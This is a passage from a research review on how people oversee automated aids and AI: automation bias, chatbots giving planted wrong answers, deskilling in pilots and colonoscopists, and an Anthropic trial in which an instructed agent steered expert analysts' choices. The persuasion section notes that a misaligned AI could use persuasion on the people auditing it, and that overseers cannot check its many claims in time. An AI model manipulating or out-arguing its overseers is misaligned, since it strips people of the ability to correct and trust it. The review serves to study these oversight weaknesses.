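Rosbach and colleagues also found that the experts moved further towards the AI when they had only ten seconds. The experts abandoned 19 correct judgements because of the AI both with and without the countdown, but the resulting errors were larger with it. With so few cases, that difference in size could be due to chance.

### Why practice gives limited protection

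Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010) proposed that complacency and automation bias both come from how people distribute their attention. People can't watch everything, so they give less attention to whatever seems to work without supervision. When an automated system is reliable, this usually does no harm and leaves more attention for other work. Each time nothing goes wrong, people have a little more reason not to monitor the system. The habit produces a visible mistake only when the system fails, and by then it may have become strong.

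This explains Skitka's results well. Students without an aid had to watch the gauges because nothing else would alert them to an event, and they noticed nearly every one. Students with an aid had a constant joystick task and a machine that alerted them to most events. They doubted the machine, but could still fail to look at a gauge when it mattered.

It also explains why practice may not help. Someone who uses a reliable machine for months gets hardly any practice in catching its errors, and mostly learns that checking finds nothing. Expertise helps people interpret evidence, but only if they look at it. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Mosier's group in which experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss problems that the automation had not announced.

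In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, pathologists with more years of experience relied less on the AI. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its answer), those with over 15 years of experience scored about 0.18 lower than those with under five, after accounting for confidence. The difference is moderate, given an average of 0.51, and only two participants were in the least experienced group. Experience seems to protect doctors more than pilots in these studies, perhaps because a pathologist's whole task is to look at the tissue image, which is harder to neglect than a gauge in a cockpit. Relying less on the AI is not always an advantage, because an experienced doctor may also reject correct advice.

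Researchers in Berlin built a simulation to find out whether people look at the evidence before accepting an automated diagnosis. The participant supervises the life-support system of a space capsule. When something breaks, an aid names the fault, and the participant can check this by clicking on the relevant tanks, flow meters and graphs. Each reading stays hidden until the participant clicks on it and then appears for only ten seconds, so the computer has a record of what the person opened before accepting the diagnosis.

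*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reviews two earlier experiments with this method, in which 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. Most of those participants had not checked it properly, as the attention theory would predict, but a minority had opened every reading they needed. Based on their own experiments, Manzey and colleagues suggest that in such cases some people notice that the readings contradict the aid but decide to believe the aid anyway, while others look at the readings without taking in what they mean.

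That possibility makes it harder to judge people who defer morally. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which people never consult the contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they know about it and follow the machine anyway. They associate the weak form with negligence and the strong form with giving up one's own judgement. Somebody who opens every reading but fails to absorb the contradiction fits neither description. This person would also satisfy an employer who demanded proof of checking.

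The attention theory explains other results less well. It was based largely on studies of people doing several things at once, but Jovchevski and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera (2017) that found automation bias in people with a single task, such as reading heart traces. Perhaps attention can drift within one task too, or the machine's answer may influence how people interpret evidence they are looking at closely. The second explanation is more plausible for the tissue images, where the experts' estimates shifted towards the AI's number whether or not it was accurate, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

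Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment in which Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder (2001) gave pilots an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Pilots made more correct decisions with the aid than without it when it was right, but did worse with it when it was wrong. They often followed its wrong advice even though the movement of the aircraft contradicted it. The aid's errors harmed their decisions more when it told them what to do than when it only told them where the ice was.

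### People who abandon a better algorithm

If a machine's record of success makes people stop checking, seeing it fail should make them start again. Manzey and colleagues found that an aid's failures affected people's behaviour more strongly than its successes. The participants in the robot experiment ignored a failure they had seen minutes earlier, but they were in a hurry and may have thought the robot knew something they didn't.

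Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found that people can also react too strongly to a machine's mistakes. They asked participants to forecast outcomes such as how well business-school applicants would do on their course, and paid them for accuracy. Some participants first watched a statistical model make forecasts. All then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the model, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the person. Dietvorst and colleagues called this algorithm aversion.

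Dietvorst's participants behaved differently from Skitka's students partly because they had a different task. They had time to compare the model with an alternative, and they chose once which to rely on. Skitka's students already had the aid and had to decide event by event whether to check it, while busy with something else. The same person could refuse to adopt a good forecasting program after seeing it miss badly, then approve its results without reading them once an employer had installed it. Neither experiment shows how people treat machines in general. Rejecting good advice was the more common mistake in Berger and colleagues' pooled data, which makes a universal tendency to defer even less likely.

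Both kinds of mistake reduce the value of putting a person and a machine together. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments that measured how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The combination did better than people alone, so the AI usually helped them, but in many cases they could have done better still by leaving the decision to the AI.

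The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Combining them tended to improve on people's performance when people were better, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The formula for the value of a check gives one reason to expect this, since a machine that is rarely wrong leaves a person few errors to correct. Vaccaro and colleagues also found losses mainly in tasks that involved making decisions, and better results in tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images.

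Expecting a person and a machine together to do at least as well as the better of the two alone is a demanding standard, because in practice nobody may know in advance which is better. The comparison also doesn't show whether people accepted the machine's errors or rejected its correct answers. Skitka's students met the standard. The aid alone handled 88 events out of 100 correctly, students alone handled about 84, and students with the aid handled about 89. They could have handled all 100, because the gauges in front of them never failed.

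### Planted errors and rare ones

The aid in Skitka's experiment went wrong 12 times in 67 minutes. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment saw a wrong suggestion in 12 of 50 images. A machine that was wrong this often would be unlikely to stay in use for long in a cockpit, and someone working with a good one might go months without seeing a serious error.

Experiments with frequent errors can still establish causes. Skitka gave both groups the same events, so the aid caused the large difference in how many they missed. It is much harder to use her 41% to predict what would happen at an airline. If the attention theory is right, people who almost never see a machine fail should check it less than her students did, and so catch a smaller share of its errors. The errors of a very reliable machine may also be harder to recognise, as Edakoth and colleagues found with faces.

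Other differences between experiments and real work suggest that professionals would defer less. A pilot who makes a mistake may die and a doctor may be sued, while an undergraduate in an experiment loses nothing. Professionals can also ask a colleague, order another test or come back to the case later, which few experiments allow. We don't know how far these advantages offset the loss of vigilance that comes from using a machine that nearly always works.

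Experimenters also decide how unreasonable it is to defer. The students in Skitka's experiment knew their instruments were perfect, so obeying an instruction that contradicted a gauge was plainly a mistake. In a real aircraft, gauges can fail too, so when a warning system and an instrument disagree, the warning system may be right. A pilot who follows it may be making a reasonable decision even if it turns out to be wrong.

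Researchers can make an experiment more realistic by letting people work with a reliable aid for a long time and then giving each person a single error. In the Berlin experiments, people behaved differently once they had seen the aid fail, so any error after the first tests someone who has been warned. But using one error per person makes research expensive, because estimating a catch rate of about 50% to within ten percentage points takes roughly 100 errors, and therefore 100 people.

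Waiting for errors to occur naturally takes even longer. If a diagnostic system is wrong once in 1,000 cases, a hospital would have to follow about 100,000 cases to collect those 100 errors, and would need an independent way to find the ones its doctors missed. It could collect errors faster by planting wrong suggestions among real patients' scans, but somebody would have to reliably remove every one before it affected treatment.

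## Experiments with chatbots and AI agents

Unlike cockpit aids, which announce a fire or name a fault, chatbots answer almost any question in fluent prose and give reasons. AI agents can also do much of a task while discussing it with the person in charge. Reasons give people something to check, but they can also make a wrong answer sound right. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers have decided in advance when the machine would be wrong, as in the older automation experiments.

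### Following wrong answers to puzzles

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles that each had an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball seems to cost 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants had a ChatGPT assistant, running GPT-4o, that they could consult or ignore. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the obvious but wrong answer to the rest. It sounded confident and gave a short explanation in both cases.

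In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked alone and 238 had the assistant.

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No assistant | 45.8% |
| Assistant gave right answers | 71.0% |
| Assistant gave wrong answers | 31.5% |

People with the assistant rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people working alone. Some of that increase was justified, because they got about 51% of the puzzles right, five or six percentage points more than people without it. But their confidence rose twice as much as their accuracy, and it did not fall significantly among those who happened to get more wrong advice.

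Shaw and Nave call this behaviour cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own intuition and reasoning. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person deliberately hands over part of a task, as with a calculator, but keeps thinking about the result. The experiments recorded people's answers but not how they reached them, so anyone who gave the same wrong answer as the assistant was counted as surrendering. That would include someone who worked through the bat-and-ball puzzle, wrongly arrived at 10 cents and only then saw the assistant give the same answer.

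Two figures are cited for how often people accepted wrong answers, 80% and 73%. Both are correct, but they cover different sets of experiments. When people consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they followed it in 79.8% of cases in the first experiment and 73.2% across all three, which included groups with a time limit or with payment. Across all three, people overrode the assistant and got the puzzle right in 19.7% of these cases, and overrode it but were still wrong in 7.1%.

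Both figures cover only the puzzles on which people consulted the assistant. In the first experiment, people consulted it on 53% of the puzzles where it would have been wrong, so they took its wrong answer on about 42% of all such puzzles.

Many people who followed the assistant's wrong answers would have been wrong anyway, since these were the answers people working alone are tempted to give. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points across all puzzles. If it affected only people who asked for it, it lowered their accuracy by about 27 points on the puzzles where they asked. So for every 100 times people asked and got a wrong answer, they followed it about 80 times, but they would otherwise have been right in only about 27 of those cases.

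Right advice raised accuracy by 25 points across all puzzles, more than wrong advice lowered it. If people had treated the assistant the same way however often it was wrong, it would have helped them on average as long as it was wrong less than about 64% of the time. The break-even error rate for the aid in Skitka's flight simulator was about 20%. The rates differ mainly because Skitka's students had perfect gauges and did very well without help, while people working alone on these puzzles got more than half of them wrong.

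Doctors can check a chatbot's medical answers against their own knowledge. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that tested how they handle faulty advice. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received some with serious errors that the researchers had inserted.

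The newsletter AI-Rx reports that the errors affected three of the six cases, and that physicians scored 73.3% with the flawed suggestions and 84.9% with the error-free ones. If the errors made no difference to the other three cases, the gap on the affected cases was about 23 points. AI-Rx blames "AI exposure" for the lower score, but both groups had ChatGPT. Because no group worked without advice, some of the gap may reflect help the physicians missed rather than harm from being misled. Either way, the course did not enable them to make up for the errors.

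### Fewer people admit they don't know

A person who doubts a machine's answer can sometimes withhold judgment without having a better answer. A doctor can order another test, and an official can refer a case to someone else. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied whether people still withhold judgment when an AI offers an answer. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about visual details in films, such as which vehicle a character drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Participants could always write "I don't know" or leave the answer blank.

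Marcoccia and colleagues chose these questions because the AI model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got them wrong almost every time. They looked for details too minor to appear in much online text. In all but the first experiment, the advice came from a stored set of the model's wrong answers. The results therefore show how people respond to wrong advice, not how often chatbots give it. When the researchers tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on the same questions, these models often answered correctly, though all three failed the question about the vehicle.

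In the first experiment, people withheld an answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it. In a repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%. In a later experiment with 843 participants, some were paid for accuracy. The table shows the results of that experiment, with the share of wrong answers calculated by subtraction.

| | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
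| No AI, no payment | 28% | 32% | 40% |
| AI, no payment | 11% | 2% | 87% |
| No AI, payment | 27% | 41% | 32% |
| AI, payment | 16% | 8% | 76% |

Without payment, access to the AI raised the share of wrong answers by 47 percentage points. About 30 of those points came from answers that would otherwise have been "I don't know", and 17 from answers that would otherwise have been right. Counting only right answers would have shown the 17-point drop but not the shift from "I don't know" to wrong answers.

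Some of the right answers that people abandoned were probably guesses. The marking was generous, accepting "a car" for the vehicle and green, brown or blue for the colour of a cartoon turtle. A person who remembered nothing of the film could easily score a point with a plausible guess, then lose it by copying a more specific, wrong answer from the AI.

Confidence rose much more than it did with the puzzles. In the one experiment that measured it, people who were not paid for accuracy rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it, while their share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. Perhaps people solving a puzzle still do some reasoning of their own, which they can doubt, whereas people who can't remember a film can base their confidence only on the AI's answer.

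In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically beside each question, much as AI summaries now appear above search results. The share of "I don't know" answers fell from 35% to 1%.

It is debatable whether this was over-deference. The participants had no warning that the AI was bad at these questions, and a chatbot often knows things that its user doesn't. If the AI had been right, answering instead of saying "I don't know" would have been an improvement. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether people stop saying this to the same degree when the advice is usually correct. Still, the participants had no good evidence for a confidence of 76, because they had only one source and few of them knew enough about the films to check it.

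These results look very different from those of Berger and colleagues, whose participants mostly kept their correct answers when an AI disagreed. Those participants had to answer before they saw the AI's advice, whereas people in the chatbot experiments could see it first. This difference may not fully explain the results, since the tasks and machines also varied, but it makes treating either set of results as the normal human response to AI risky.

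### When mistakes cost money

Both research teams also tested whether people would be more careful if they had something to gain. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, 450 people solved the puzzles, and about half of them received 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer. These participants also learned straight away whether each answer was right. They overrode 42% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the other group. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92% against 88%), which suggests that they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones (higher "sensitivity" in signal detection theory), not just more suspicious.

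| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 42% | 64% |
| Assistant gave right answers | 69% | 81% |
| Assistant gave wrong answers | 31% | 46% |

Payment and feedback helped people just as much when they worked alone. As a result, wrong advice still lowered their scores by about 19 points compared with having no assistant, against 12 points in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, since each person solved only one puzzle unaided, but there is no sign that payment and feedback reduced the harm from wrong advice.

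The same participants got both payment and feedback, so the experiment can't show which mattered. Feedback may explain much of the effect, since a person who has just seen the assistant fail knows to check the next answer. Few jobs provide feedback so quickly. A doctor may not learn that a diagnosis was wrong until months later, if at all.

Marcoccia and colleagues gave no feedback. They paid people 10 cents for a right answer, deducted 10 cents for a wrong one and paid nothing for "I don't know", so an answer was worth giving only if it was more likely right than wrong. Payment led people to consult the AI on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and they answered more questions correctly. Even so, they said "I don't know" only 8% of the time, compared with 41% for people who were paid but had no AI. Under the payment rule, the figures in the earlier table imply an average loss of about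 6 cents per question with the AI and half a cent without it. Ten cents is a very small stake, and these experiments don't show how people would behave if their job or reputation were at risk.

In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle reduced unaided accuracy from 47% to 33%. Under the same limit, people who used the assistant at least twice solved 71% of the puzzles when its answers were right and 12% when they were wrong. These people had chosen to use it often, so they may have differed from the rest in other ways. Still, the results suggest why people in a hurry would find a chatbot attractive and why they would do badly when it was wrong.

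### Steering expert analysts

Unlike a puzzle that takes a minute or two and has one right answer, professional work with an AI agent can involve a long series of choices, many of them without a single right answer, and the agent may influence every one. Anthropic published a trial of such work on 27 October, according to The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*.

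Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* gives the fullest account. Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin recruited 61 analysts with experience of causal inference, which means using data to work out what causes what. Fifty used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and eleven chose to work without an agent. The analysts had to determine whether a fictional cooperative's advisory programme made farms more productive, and recommend expanding or ending it.

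The analysts had to make four choices, each between two defensible options. They had to choose whether to measure productivity as harvest per hectare or per unit of cost, which method of comparison to use, which farms to count and how to weight the data. For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and the analysts did not know this. The agent had instructions to argue for its option without misrepresenting the data, and to abandon it if the evidence went against it.

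The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Without the agent's influence, agreement would have averaged 50%, even if all the analysts had preferred the same option, because a coin flip decided which option the agent favoured. An option was about 72 percentage points more likely to be chosen when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative (86% against 14%). Agreement ranged from 81% on which farms to count to 92% on how to measure productivity, according to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*.

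The agent also influenced analysts who had stated a preference before it made its case. They switched 60% of the time when it argued for the other option, compared with 6% when it agreed with them.

Mediafax reports that 77% of the analysts reused the agent's arguments in at least one written answer, sometimes almost word for word, while 15% mentioned that the arguments came from an AI. Of those who filled in a questionnaire afterwards, 52% thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's. Obozrevatel reports that the agent had influenced them about as much as it influenced the analysts who said it had taken the lead. Professionals' own accounts may therefore be a poor measure of how much they rely on AI.

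These results don't necessarily show poor judgement, because both options were defensible and an analyst who agreed with the agent was not making a mistake. Someone with no strong view about hectares and costs can reasonably accept a sensible argument from a colleague. The trial measured the agent's influence on the analysts, so it doesn't show how many of an agent's real errors they would have caught.

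The influence could still do harm. An analyst who hears a strong case for one option may never properly consider the other. Independent analysts also have different habits and preferences, which partly cancel out across a field of research. If they all use the same model, and it always favours the same option, their results will lean in one direction and appear to confirm each other. The Insider quotes the researchers' concern that arbitrary AI preferences could influence policy and research even though nobody chose them.

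The 86% figure is probably higher than it would be in ordinary work, because the researchers strengthened the agent's preferences to measure their effect. An agent with a mild preference, or one that set out both options, would presumably have had less influence.

The agent also had much less influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it favoured the alternative. This 18-point gap is a quarter of the 72-point gap for the analytical choices, and with only 50 analysts it could easily be due to chance. Obozrevatel explains that by this stage the analysts had a numerical result to compare with a threshold, since the programme had to raise productivity by 3% to 4%. Having a standard set in advance may have made them harder to sway. But the earlier choices helped to determine the numerical result,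 so the agent could have affected the recommendation without arguing for it.

The agent may also have helped. The 50 analysts who used it took a median of 65 minutes, and three of them made serious methodological errors. The 11 who worked without it took a median of 90 minutes, and six of them made such errors. Those 11 had chosen to work without an agent and had less experience on average, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the agent. Still, an employer might accept some steering on matters of taste in exchange for fewer serious errors.

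### Is a more capable machine harder to resist?

If people find it harder to disagree with a machine as it becomes more capable, they will catch a smaller share of its errors just as those errors become rarer. Research on persuasion offers some indirect evidence. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people to rate their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader. The AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary people did. It also moved them 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters did, even though the debaters, who included four world champions, had helped choose the topics and had researched them in advance.

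Coaching made little difference. When 43 of the debaters returned after eight hours of practising against the AI and studying what it would have written in their place, the AI still beat them by 4.1 points. In a separate experiment with real money, the AI increased donations to Save the Children by 21p for each £1 people could give, compared with 7p for professional canvassers.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very closely, more closely than the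 number of accurate claims did. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

Conversations lasted about 14 minutes, far too short to look up 37 claims, and participants evidently could not pick out the false ones without looking them up. This is a problem for anyone who has to check a machine's work by reading the machine's own argument for it. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the possibility that an AI system with the wrong objectives could use persuasion on the people auditing it.

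However, their experiments did not test that. Nobody had asked the participants to supervise the AI, and opinions about policy are not right or wrong in the way a diagnosis is, so changing one's mind about a policy is different from approving a machine's mistake. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. Such slow fading would do little to help an overseer who immediately approves an irreversible action.

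The experiments also compared AI with people, so they do not directly test whether a stronger AI is harder to resist than a weaker one. Earlier systems could not match professional debaters, so greater capability has probably helped. But limiting the length and speed of the AI's replies removed its advantage over coached debaters, even though the underlying model was just as capable. A weaker model that wrote as much might therefore be nearly as persuasive, provided its claims sounded plausible.

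People also accept mistakes from machines that are not among the most advanced. GPT-4o was an old model by 2026, and Step 3.5 Flash could not answer the questions it was given, yet people followed both readily. A direct test would give people the same wrong answers from a weaker and a stronger system, after they had used each enough to learn how reliable it was, but none of these experiments did that.

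## Studies of skill lost through automation

Experiments with planted errors can show how people respond to a machine's answer in the moment, but not how years of relying on a machine affect their ability to work without it. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about the operators of industrial plants, makes the classic argument that this ability decays.

Bainbridge starts with a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operators keep whatever the designer can't automate, which is mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. When an experienced operator adjusts a process, the output moves smoothly to its new level, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. But physical skills fade without use, and automating the routine work removes the practice that maintained them,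 so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may control the process like a beginner. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also becomes harder to recall without that practice. Operators then need more skill than usual when they take over, because something has already gone wrong.

Watching the machine is no easier. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can alert them to problems, but somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

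Bainbridge also describes a problem that practice cannot solve, and says it gives the operator "an impossible task". A company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, so the operator can't check in real time that its decisions are correct, and can only judge whether they look acceptable. If the company automated the decision because human judgement wasn't good enough, the operator's judgement is a poor standard for checking the computer.

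That claim is too strong as a general rule, because checking an answer can be much easier than producing one. The students in Skitka's flight simulator could have caught every false instruction by looking at a gauge. The claim is more convincing when decisions are fast and nobody can tell until later whether they were good.

### What airline pilots remember

Bainbridge reported no measurements of operators before and after automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator with different parts of the automation turned off. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying experience, most of it in highly automated aircraft.

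The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows which way to steer) off. Yet when the pilots flew an arrival without either, they stayed on course in 47 of 48 assignments. They strayed from their assigned speed or altitude a little more often than with the autopilot on, though this could be due to chance.

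The pilots did much worse at the thinking that goes with flying by hand. Casner told Inside Science that keeping a picture of the aircraft's position in one's head is "flat-out intellectual work". All of them had learned to navigate by radio beacon, without a computer tracking the route, but none still practised it. Nearly all could tune the equipment and reach the beacon, but seven then misjudged the point at which a pilot must abandon a landing, six flew the wrong heading afterwards and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

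The researchers also disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, without telling the pilots, and then made some instruments fail. Nearly every pilot said aloud that something was wrong, but many did not work out what. When the altimeter in front of them lagged, 12 of the 16 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, including all five who never checked another altimeter. These pilots followed the faulty gauge and disregarded the flight director, an automated aid that was correct. Weak diagnostic skill can therefore also lead people to overrule a machine that is right.

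Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so they inferred the loss of skill from the pilots' past training in these tasks. A 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch and colleagues makes this inference more plausible. They trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' hand-eye skills had held up well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to track the aircraft's position had deteriorated significantly.

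Airline pilots are supposed to follow what the automation does rather than sit idle. Casner and colleagues asked 16 pilots roughly every two minutes what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). The researchers suggest that pilots who stop following the automation may lose their navigation skill. But inattentive pilots may always have been worse navigators, and the sample is too small to settle the matter.

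### Finding polyps with the AI switched off

Medical records let researchers compare the same professionals before and after they start working with a machine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on, so the same doctors regularly worked without it.

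| | Examinations | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by six percentage points, or about a fifth, with a statistical uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5 points. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years of experience. The fall remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

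The last row of the table does not fit easily with the theory that the AI eroded the doctors' skill. In a randomised trial, this AI system raised detection by about 20%. The same gain would have taken these doctors from 28.4% to about 34%. With the AI on, they found adenomas slightly less often than they had before it was introduced. Either they had become so much worse that the AI could not make up the difference, or something else lowered detection whether or not the AI was on.

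A change in the patients is one possible explanation for the fall in detection. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. Those patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also acknowledge that detection fell most at the two centres with the highest initial rates, which would tend to happen by chance alone. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

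Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned that factors other than AI might have influenced the findings of Budzyń's study. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in that study. In reply to letters from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) and others, Budzyń's team said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to provide definitive conclusions.

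Even if the AI did cause the fall, it may have made doctors complacent rather than less skilled. Doctors with decades of experience are unlikely to forget within three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the AI become less focused and less motivated without it, and they cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less while using such a system. Complacency carried over from working with the AI might fade soon after the AI is removed.

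A later trial in Norway is consistent with this idea. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before using AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterward. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change between the first phase and the last in either group.

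This doesn't refute the Polish result, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided performance. The Norwegian estimate for experienced doctors is also imprecise enough to allow for a fall of about five points. The AI made no measurable difference to those doctors while it was on. They may have paid little attention to it and kept searching as they always had, which would have given their skills no reason to decline. For the less experienced doctors, about 17 months passed between the first and last phases, and what they learned in that time could have hidden a loss.

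### Never acquiring the skill

The doctors in the Polish study were already experts. A beginner who works with a machine from the start may never acquire the skill, which some call never-skilling to distinguish it from deskilling. Bainbridge also anticipated this when she wrote that the automated plants of her time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, and that nobody could expect later generations to have them.

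The distinction between deskilling and never-skilling matters because an expert who is out of practice has skills to refresh, whereas a person who never learned them may not know what a correct result looks like. Researchers must compare the same people at different times to show deskilling, but they can show never-skilling by comparing beginners who learn with the machine to those who learn without it.

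Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised trial as part of research at Anthropic. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, and gave them up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half of them had a GPT-4o assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

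Programmers who had used the AI assistant scored about 50% and the others 65%, according to The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds*. (Shen and Tamkin describe the gap as 17%, but 4.15 points out of 27 is 15%.) The assistant did not save a significant amount of time on average, though everyone who had it finished and four of the 26 others did not. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned.

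The programmers with AI used it in very different ways:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
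| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, slightly better than the programmers without AI. So having the assistant did not stop people from learning if they used it to understand the code. But these results don't show that anyone who asks for explanations will learn just as well, because the groups were tiny and the programmers chose how to use the assistant. Curious or able programmers may be more likely to ask for explanations, and they might have scored well however they used it.

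The trial covered at most 35 minutes of learning, with a quiz straight afterwards, so it doesn't show how these programmers would compare after a year. Its pilot runs suggest it may be hard to keep people practising. In the first, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, with stricter warnings, about a quarter still did.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a similar experiment with logic puzzles. Participants asked the AI for help more often when it cost less, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone. Participants chose when to ask, so part of the difference may be because those who were struggling asked more.

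Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell whether people are learning. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice site that does not enforce limits on AI, and checked which of them qualified for supervised competitions that ban it. The results are consistent with the qualifying rounds admitting people who use AI to add to their practice and excluding those who use it to replace practice. People in both groups could submit equally good work on the site, so an employer who saw only that work could not tell who had the skill.

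*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes this problem more generally. Records of AI use cover very large numbers of workers but don't show what they learn, while controlled experiments measure learning, but only in small groups. The paper explicitly does not claim that AI has been shown to erode learning at scale.

### Why surveys cannot establish a loss

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), a study for Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, surveyed 319 knowledge workers rather than testing them, and collected 936 examples of how they used AI at work. Workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking about its output, while those with more confidence in their own skills reported more, according to Campus Technology's *Study: Generative AI Could Inhibit Critical Thinking* (2025).

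These answers describe how much effort people made on a task, not how much they could make. Somebody may barely check an AI's draft of a routine email because little depends on it, and still examine a contract closely. To find a loss of ability, the researchers would have needed to test the same workers without AI at two times, or compare them with similar people who did not use it, but everyone in the survey used AI at least once a week. The direction of cause is also unclear, since people who never liked checking details may find it easiest to trust the AI.

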